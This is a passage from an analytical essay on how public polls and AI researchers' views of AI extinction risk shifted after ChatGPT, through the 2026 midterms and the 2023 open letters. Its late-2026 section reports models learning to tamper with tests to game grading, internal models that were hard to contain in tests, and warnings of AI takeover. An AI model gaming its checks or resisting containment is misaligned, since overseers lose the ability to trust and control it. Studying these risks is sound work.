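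Dubèl and colleagues examined whether coverage changed what readers thought, which neither Ryazanov and colleagues nor Bruinsma and colleagues did. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT had set off a moral panic, the sociologists' term for a burst of hostile public concern that exaggerates a threat. They compared 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 with their panel's answers.

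The researchers found no clear sign of a panic. Coverage rose early in the year and then fell, and the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT went down. Over the year, the panel came to expect ChatGPT to have a somewhat smaller and slightly better effect on society.

Dubèl and colleagues estimated how much news about ChatGPT each person had seen by multiplying how often the person read each outlet by how much that outlet had published on the subject in the previous four weeks. Exposure helped people find out that ChatGPT existed. The study's model predicts that 54% of people with fairly high exposure would hear of it between surveys, against 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But people whose newspapers were more negative about ChatGPT did not become more negative themselves.

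This is weak evidence against the idea that newspapers frightened the public. Somebody who reads a paper four days a week may skip every article about technology, so such a rough measure can easily miss a real effect. The researchers also scored only sentences that named ChatGPT, so they would have missed warnings about future AI that didn't name it. They had no data from before the release, so they could not have seen a jump in December 2022.

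### Awareness of AI as an extinction risk

The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked awareness in the United States with its open question about the causes of extinction, but its samples are small. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives a particular answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 300 people in each survey, the margins are as follows.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error |
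|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ± 2.9 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ± 3.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ± 4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ± 4.8 points |
| 2026 | 34% | ± 5.4 points |

A change between two surveys is probably real if it exceeds the square root of the sum of their squared margins of error. For the rise from 12% to 15%, that threshold is √(3.7² + 4.0²), or about 5.5 points, well above the actual change of 3 points. The rise from 7% to 12% barely exceeds its threshold of 4.7 points, while the rise from 7% to 24% is three times its threshold.

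These margins cover only random sampling error, and the Observatory's paid volunteers are not a random sample. Otto, who wrote up the first four surveys for the Observatory, called the method rough and said that some respondents do not take the questions seriously. These problems matter less for the trend if similar people sign up each year. But people who do paid tasks online may have had increasing contact with AI, in which case the trend among other Americans would be less steep.

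A poll from August 2025 gives some reason to suspect this. In YouGov's *Survey* (2025), 16% of American adults chose robots or AI when asked to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. More chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) or an asteroid (22%). Four months later, the Observatory got 24% for AI without showing respondents a list. The comparison is not exact, because a list reminds people of asteroids and volcanoes as well as AI.

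The British poll is more useful for the years before ChatGPT, which the Observatory's series does not cover. YouGov also asked Britons whether their government should be making realistic plans for threats from robots and AI. About 27% agreed in 2016, 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Nearly half of that increase came before ChatGPT's release. Many people were apparently ready to agree that AI was a threat some time before they began to think of it unprompted.

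### Concern before and after the release

Pew Research Center was one of the few pollsters to ask nearly the same question about AI before and after ChatGPT's release. In November 2021, 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 2022 survey, which found 38%, ran from 12 to 18 December, about two weeks after the release. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the near-identical results suggest that ChatGPT's arrival did not alarm people at once.

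The rise to 52% came between that December and early August 2023. In those months people tried ChatGPT or watched their children use it, OpenAI released a much more capable model, and scientists and executives issued public warnings. Pew's figures cannot show how much each of these contributed. Over the same period, the share who felt both emotions equally fell by 10 points, and the share who felt more excited fell by 5.

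The overall figure has stayed within two points of 52% since 2023, but opinion has changed. McClain and Park (2026) break the figure down by age in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Age | More concerned, Dec 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |

Adults under 30 have become much more worried about AI since 2023, while people aged 50 to 64 have become much less worried, and the two changes nearly cancel out. Young adults use chatbots heavily, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their worry.

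Differences by age also show that unease about AI in daily life is distinct from fear of extinction. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. When Pew asked about AI in daily life that summer, worry was highest in the oldest group and lowest in the youngest.

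### The dip in 2024

The share of Americans who said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race fell after 2023, at least in YouGov's polls.

| Date | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov (2023) gives the November 2023 figure, MarketingProfs reported the 2024 figure, and YouGov (2025) gives the last two. The later figures come from samples of about 1,100 people, so each could be off by about 4 points. The 10-point fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to be chance, but the 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is only just large enough to be convincing.

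Answers to another question changed in much the same way. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. But Pew's measure of concern barely moved over those years, and the Observatory's measure of awareness, if anything, went up. So some people seem to have stopped worrying about the danger for a while in 2024, although they had not forgotten it.

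One likely reason is that the warnings of spring 2023 were no longer in the news, though the three news studies can't be used to check this because none runs past October 2023. It seems less likely that people relaxed because they got used to chatbots. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they knew a fair amount about AI continued to rise, from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, yet by 2026 Americans were becoming more negative again.

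When concern returned, it was at least as widespread as in the first wave. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports a similar change in Quinnipiac University polls. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. ChatGPT's release, more than three years earlier, may have started the change in public opinion, but it can hardly be the direct cause of a rise that began in 2025, after concern had fallen. Later developments, such as more capable systems, fears for jobs and the building of data centres, are better explanations.

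### How many people fear extinction

Polls put the share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity anywhere from a sixth to nearly three quarters, depending on the question. The highest figure comes from a late September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A June poll found a much lower share, as Jain (2026) described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* for the magazine The Argument.

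| Question, in brief | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI among the likeliest causes of extinction? (choose up to three) | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | Jain, June 2026 | 27% |
| Are you concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% |
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |

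The wording surely accounts for much of the spread, though opinion may also have moved between mid-2025 and late 2026. A person can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading as long as "a risk" can mean a small one.

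In April 2023, YouGov tested whether its survey design was prompting people to say they were concerned about extinction from AI. Its first poll, of more than 20,000 adults, found 46% concerned, but it had asked about extinction right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". For a second poll, of 1,000 people, YouGov moved that question to later in the survey, let respondents say that extinction from AI was impossible, and put AI in a list of nine possible causes. It again found 46% concerned.

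The result was therefore robust, but the rest of the list shows how easily people express concern. Two thirds were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, just over half said the same about a pandemic or climate change, and 25% about an alien invasion. Yet only 43% had said earlier in the survey that they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about extinction by AI must also be concerned about extinction in general. YouGov's explanation is that naming a specific cause makes a danger easier to imagine, so people are more likely to say that it concerns them.

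The way pollsters find respondents may matter as well. YouGov uses panels that anyone can join, and Roser left out all such polls when he compared recent surveys. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Careless or joking answers could inflate the share who fear aliens and, to some extent, the share who fear AI. They cannot explain Quinnipiac's 73%, because Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers.

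The five surveys that Roser kept in his comparison all used random samples, and in each one more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's survey, 52% were negative and 9% positive. In a University of Pennsylvania survey about AI's effect on the country, 42% were negative and 17% positive. But these results don't measure concern about superintelligence specifically, because four of the five questions were about daily life or society in general, and the fifth was only about whether AI will do more good or harm.

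People who fear that AI will harm humanity may be thinking of human misuse rather than AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so by themselves. Both could in principle end in catastrophe, but only the second is the danger that Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about.

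### Jobs, bills and children

When pollsters ask about both extinction and more ordinary worries, people usually express more concern about the ordinary ones. In June 2025, YouGov found 63% of Americans very concerned about AI spreading fake video and audio, 50% about people becoming too dependent on technology and 49% about a loss of creativity. Only 16% were very concerned about the end of the human race. When YouGov asked about technology in general in March 2026, 79% were concerned about its effect on children's development and 41% about some technology ending humanity. In Britain in 2023, 17% said their first thoughts about AI concerned an apocalypse, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society.

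More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park report that the share who expect this over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup, which asked about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

People are much less worried about their own jobs. In July 2023, 35% of American workers told YouGov they were concerned that AI would cost them their job or cut their hours or pay. The figure was 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. Most workers, then, expect AI to take jobs, but not their own. These beliefs are compatible, since if AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would be right on both counts. But if the losses are large, some of the workers who expect to keep their jobs must be wrong.

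Electricity bills became an AI issue because of the data centres that train and run the models. Birnbaum reports that in March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which only 28% were opposed and 37% were in favour. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 to the monthly bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. When asked for their biggest worry, 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs and 21% named job losses.

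Pew's question about daily life covers all of these worries, so not everyone in the 52% was necessarily persuaded by the argument that began on the Extropians list.

### Priority, and the 2026 midterm elections

Whether Americans believe AI may well wipe out humanity has almost no bearing on whether they treat AI as an important political issue. In the poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain described, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of all voters polled, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two issues.

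That leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 2 in 27 of the voters who thought extinction likely, or 7%, ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with about 4 in 73, or 5%, of everyone else. These numbers are too heavily rounded for the difference to be meaningful.

Some of these voters may have said "likely" without much thought. Others may believe it but see no candidate who would act on it, consider it a problem for later, or have more pressing worries, such as a mortgage they can't pay. Wlezien's point about the economy applies here too, because a list of only two issues leaves little room for AI. Jain and a colleague thought the danger would remain theoretical to voters until they saw AI change their own lives, and that their opinions could then change quickly. Jain compared the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular,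 but they had not shown how badly Republicans would suffer after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022.

AI was unpopular with voters, who rated it below Immigration and Customs Enforcement in an NBC News poll that Birnbaum mentions. In 2026 most also wanted development to slow down. In February, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and the Associated Press and NORC found nearly the same share, 64%, in October. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Independent safety standards had 86% support, even if they slowed progress.

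The congressional elections of November 2026 tested whether concern about AI would decide votes. People on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those who put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to the industry. The Democrats won both houses by wide margins.

The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that AI was a newly prominent issue and that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These were the worries that had ranked highest in polls, and extinction was not among them. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

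The polls suggest that AI was unlikely to swing an election. An issue can do that only if voters care about it and see a difference between the candidates. Few voters ranked AI among the most important issues, and concern about it was nearly as common among Republicans (49%) as among Democrats (56%) in a Pew survey, so neither party had much reason to defend the technology.

Transformer also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those in favour of AI safety did well. These results are limited evidence of public opinion, because campaign groups choose whom to support. When one party wins by a wide margin, a group that mostly backed that party will have a good record whatever voters think about AI. Politicians may still conclude that taking the industry's money is risky. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would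 have to sign it, and WilmerHale expected AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

Voters were much less indifferent to AI when they could vote on it directly. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Opponents of data centres won almost all of them. A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without weighing it against others, such as food prices. But these voters were deciding about power lines, water and noise in their own towns, and no state or town has yet voted on whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

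## AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

Unlike most of the public, AI researchers had often heard the argument for AI existential risk before ChatGPT came out. Between surveys taken before and after the release, they brought their forecasts of human-level AI forward by more than a decade but hardly raised their estimates of the danger. Two of the most famous researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, changed their minds much more, and both explained why.

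### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, did some of the early research that led to today's language models. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described how he had come to fear the technology he helped create.

He had known the argument for years. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its case that a very capable machine could be dangerous if its goals differed from people's. He thought the risk deserved attention and was glad somebody was studying it, but he continued his own research, which aimed to make neural networks reason deliberately. He had also worked on ethical guidelines for AI and wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

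Bengio ignored existential risk from AI mainly because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also assumed that such a distant technology would work quite differently from current AI, and that nobody could therefore design safeguards for it yet.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for failures, and those he found suggested to him that it was still far from reasoning properly. Within a month or two, he was more struck by how well it performed. The best systems, he concluded, had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had also spent two years on a method that he hoped would give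 AI systems the reasoning ability they lacked. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

A change of date can greatly increase the near-term danger even if nothing else changes. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave a formula for the risk that makes this easy to see:

risk = *P*A × (1 − (1 − *P*B) × (1 − *P*C)) × (1 − *P*D)

Here *P*A is the chance that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford. The other three probabilities assume this happens. *P*B is the chance that somebody deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, *P*C is the chance that somebody gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and *P*D is the chance that existing defences prevent a catastrophe anyway.

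As a made-up example, suppose *P*B and *P*C are both 50% and *P*D is 90%. If *P*A is 2%, the risk is 0.15%. If *P*A rises to 50%, the risk is 3.75%, or 25 times as high, even though the person making the estimate has learned nothing new about how a superhuman AI would behave.

Bengio added to Russell's central argument, though in his essay he mentions no new reason to accept it. He learned from Hinton why digital minds might far surpass human ones, and he saw AutoGPT, a program that easily turned a chatbot into an agent acting on the internet. After reading more AI safety research, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable.

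His feelings about his own work also changed. He compared the experience to thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. He wrote that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for his career. By spring he had signed the letter calling for a pause, and in August he told Time that he intended to shift his research towards safety.

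Bengio thinks this discomfort helps explain why so many able colleagues disagree with him. People want to believe their work does good, so they dismiss the thought that it might do terrible harm, or look for reassuring arguments. He added that biases probably affect his own judgement too.

Motivated disbelief is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to test and could apply to either side, because a scientist who has publicly warned of catastrophe also has a reputation to protect. It also isn't needed to explain a forecast that human-level AI was many decades away, since most of the field shared that forecast and the technology of the time gave little reason to doubt it. It better explains why someone who accepted the argument, and thought human-level AI might come within decades, gave the risk so little thought.

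Bengio's account also relies on his memory, and the details vary. In his essay, he gave his earlier forecast as "decades to centuries" and his new one as 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, with 90% confidence. In his FAQ, the earlier forecast was 20 to 100 years, and the 5 to 20 years applied to superhuman AI, with 95% confidence. Time reported that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, but in the essay he describes first looking for its mistakes and then growing worried over the winter and spring.

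Reports from the time fit the gradual version better. He first spoke publicly about the dangers in March 2023, and in May AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* still described him as not quite agreeing with Hinton. So the order of events is probably right, but his numbers are too rough to calculate much from.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023, aged 75. Fortune (2023) reported he had resigned specifically to share his concerns, but his own explanations were more mixed. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he cited both his age and his change of mind. He told Lazarus of *The Spectator* that praise for Google would be more credible if he no longer worked there, and that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself. In a later interview he said he had left because he was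 old, and had used the opportunity to warn people.

His change of mind began with a comparison between computers and brains. He told Lazarus that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on neural networks, he believed brains were better. By 2023 he suspected that digital intelligence might be better. According to Brown, he pointed out that the new language models had far fewer connections than a brain but contained perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person has. Many copies of one model can also run on different computers and share what each learns.

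Bengio used the same argument, noting that human speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that rate, transmitting a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would take about 13,000 years if each were stored in 16 bits. The comparison somewhat overstates computers' advantage, because a student can learn physics without copying every connection in the teacher's brain, but no student can learn everything the teacher knows in an afternoon.

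Hinton had revised his estimate of when AI would reach the human level, and he had also come to think it was unlikely to stop improving there. The second change matters regardless of when AI reaches that level. He expected danger because, he said, an AI that could set its own subgoals would soon find that having more control helped with its other goals. Omohundro had made much the same argument in 2008.

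Hinton also changed his forecast. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying he had thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. On another occasion he said his earlier estimate was 20 to 50 years, so his recollection of it, like Bengio's, is approximate.

Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. Their agreement is better evidence than one man's opinion, but they had been close colleagues for decades and were reacting to the same few systems. LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, saw the same systems but did not reach the same conclusions.

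### Two surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers before and after ChatGPT's release, so this evidence of their views does not depend on anyone's memory. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it emailed about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied between June and early August 2022. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 researchers from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) replied.

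In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the results with each other and with those of a similar survey from 2016. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another was when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. All respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of such machines, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Some then estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

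| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of AI better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of AI better at every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar, median | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar, mean | not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |
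| Share who want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for AI that is better than people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 14 months. GPT-4 and several rival chatbots came out in those months as well as ChatGPT, but the timing fits Bengio's and Hinton's accounts. Both men's views shifted more than the average respondent's. The survey's midpoint of 2047 is later than Bengio's whole range of 2028 to 2043.

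The mean estimate of the risk of extinction barely rose, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The spread of answers in an earlier version of the study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), implies that this rise has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, because only 149 people answered the question in 2022. The survey therefore rules out a large rise but not a small one.

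A different group of respondents estimated the chance of extinction through human inability to control AI. Their median was 10% in both years, and their mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. These estimates were higher than those for AI causing extinction in any way, although loss of control is only one of those ways and so cannot be more likely. Even though different people answered the two questions, this suggests that the gap between 5% and 10% is not very meaningful.

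On the question about long-run outcomes, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, a drop too large to be due to chance. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added ones held similar opinions.

Researchers could expect human-level AI sooner without raising their estimates of extinction risk, because the extinction questions asked in both years had no deadline. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2047 instead of 2060 can still think there is a 5% chance that it eventually ends in extinction. Bengio's formula covers only the next ten years, so an earlier date changes its result greatly. An earlier date should still raise the eventual risk for anyone who thinks alignment research needs the extra time. Perhaps few respondents considered this, or perhaps something else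 reassured them.

Researchers' support for safety work also grew mostly before ChatGPT. The share who thought society should give it more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022 and by only 2 points afterwards. In 2022, 58% of respondents said that the problem in Russell's argument about machines with the wrong goals was very important or among the most important in the field. But only 27% thought working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 40% thought it was less valuable. Before ChatGPT, many researchers thus accepted that there was a problem but left it to others, which is roughly the position Bengio remembered taking himself.

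The forecasts are not very reliable. A machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job, yet the dates for the two are 69 years apart in the 2023 survey. The typical answer was 17 years away when AI Impacts asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, but the answers implied 34 years when it asked for the chance by particular years. Comparisons between surveys are more reliable because the wording stayed almost the same.

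Critics often say that people who already worry about AI are more likely to answer such surveys. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had thought little or very little about machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar. This makes it unlikely that worried volunteers produced the result, but it also means that many of the answers behind it were quick guesses by people who had barely considered the subject.

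Other groups gave lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and people with a record of accurate forecasting put it at 0.38%. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave vastly lower estimates after seeing the odds of some rare events. A researcher who writes "5%" may therefore mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Even so, that answer contradicts the claim that people who work in AI see nothing to worry about.

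AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most of them had presumably chosen this work because they were worried, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

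### What researchers thought of the argument itself

In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, many of them doctoral students, and asked what they thought of the argument for AI risk. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to the same two conferences that AI Impacts used for its 2022 survey.

Gates asked the 97 researchers to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Such wishes are hard to turn into something a machine can optimise. Gates then asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called it valid. They were also divided over Omohundro's argument that such systems would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

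Some of those who disagreed expected researchers to solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, or tests to catch problems before release. Others thought that nobody would give a machine the kind of goal that would cause trouble, or that people would supervise it. Some pointed out that humans don't share one another's goals perfectly either.

Thirty of the people who found the first argument valid had never heard of AI alignment. This supports Karnofsky's suspicion that many researchers simply hadn't considered the argument, rather than having a refutation they hadn't shared. When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, still before ChatGPT's release, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it.

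Some interviewees may have agreed out of politeness, since it is awkward to keep rejecting an interviewer's argument face to face. Gates also chose some questions based on how interested each person seemed, and the people who classified the answers knew who had given them. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers gave than of how common each opinion was.

The researchers' expectations about timing differed greatly from today's. Of the 73 who at some point said that very general, highly capable AI would arrive, 32% mentioned a date within 50 years and 40% a date 50 to 200 years away. Those who accepted the arguments about risk were more likely to believe that such AI would ever exist.

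In a separate trial, 28 machine-learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, especially a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt. They liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI least. Many objected to philosophy and speculation and wanted empirical evidence. But the pieces they liked also tended to be less insistent about extinction, so the researchers may have preferred the milder conclusion as much as the style.

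### LeCun and Ng

LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI because they learn mostly from text, understand the physical world poorly and cannot plan well. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed a different kind of machine, which would predict the results of its possible actions and choose among them according to built-in objectives. Engineers would make some of these objectives permanent, and he has since argued that the permanent ones could serve as guardrails. On this view, people can choose a machine's objectives when they build it, and they have no reason to include the pursuit of power.

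Rapid progress in language-model systems, including in mathematics, has weakened the part of this case about timing. The part about guardrails does not depend on timing, but it applies to a design that the leading companies mostly do not use, and their models acquire many of their tendencies in training. Even with LeCun's design, engineers would have to write guardrails that ruled out every catastrophe and still let the machine do useful work, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

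Ng, who in 2015 had compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars, described a simple experiment in his newsletter in December 2023. He told GPT-4 that it could call a function that would start a nuclear war. He asked it to reduce carbon emissions and reminded it that humans cause them. However he phrased the request, GPT-4 never called the function and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign.

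This does not fit well with the old picture of an AI that takes a wish literally, like a genie. Language models became better at understanding what people mean as they became more capable, and developers have trained them to refuse obviously terrible actions. Bengio replies in his FAQ that an AI may understand what people want and still not do it. One model's good behaviour does not establish how a much more powerful model would act, particularly if that model had picked up some other goal in training. But people who predict bad behaviour should expect to see signs of it, and Ng was right to look for them.

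The sceptics' best argument is probably that AI safety will develop as aircraft safety did. Engineers build a machine, see what goes wrong and fix it, and nobody could have written useful safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio says he used to think this, but he now replies that AI, with more than 100 million people using ChatGPT, is well past the Wright brothers' stage.

His reply also supports the sceptics' case, because engineers now have real systems to study and improve. They can keep doing so as long as each failure is small enough to learn from. Investigators can look for the cause of a plane crash, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might kill the people who would investigate it. The sceptics' case therefore depends on AI's dangerous tendencies appearing while people can still correct them.

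Many AI researchers share LeCun and Ng's skepticism. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, compared with 59% in 2022. The survey also asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. About 35% of respondents thought slower AI progress would be best for humanity's future, 38% preferred faster progress and the rest chose the current speed.

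### Warnings in late 2026

By November 2026 some leading AI researchers thought disaster might be only a few years away. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

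The worry was that training rewards models for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Yudkowsky's galaxy of tiny smiling faces was an imaginary case of the same problem. Developers can study this behaviour in existing models, but predicting that such models would take over the world requires further argument, and a three-year forecast is even harder to justify.

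Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests.

Axios did not say how many employees it meant by "many", so its report cannot be compared with a survey. Some of them may have joined because they already worried about AI, and a company can gain some prestige from having a model too powerful to sell. But employees who have seen how the models behave know things that outside researchers do not. They were also worried about trouble in containing a model, whereas Bengio and Hinton in 2023 were alarmed mainly by how capable AI had become. Trouble in containing a model is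 evidence about whether people can control it, and ChatGPT provided little evidence of that kind.

Some of the employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

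## The two open letters of 2023

Because of two public texts published in the spring of 2023, politicians had to answer questions about AI existential risk. In March the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and none did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for no specific action, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

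### The request for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that outsiders be able to verify the pause, and that governments impose one if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

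The letter presents its worries as four questions, about machines spreading propaganda, machines taking all the jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. It does not use the word "extinction". Its first footnote cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about harms from language models, such as bias. The institute also asked for watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm, and help for societies whose economies AI disrupts, all of which people could support without any view about superintelligence.

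This breadth made the letter easy both to sign and to attack. Critics including Gebru accused the institute of amplifying a "futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" instead of dealing with the problems AI was already causing.

The request was also vague, because the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure, and acknowledged that the wider reforms would take longer than six months. Nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a large model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so a pause lasting until somebody did would probably have gone on for years.

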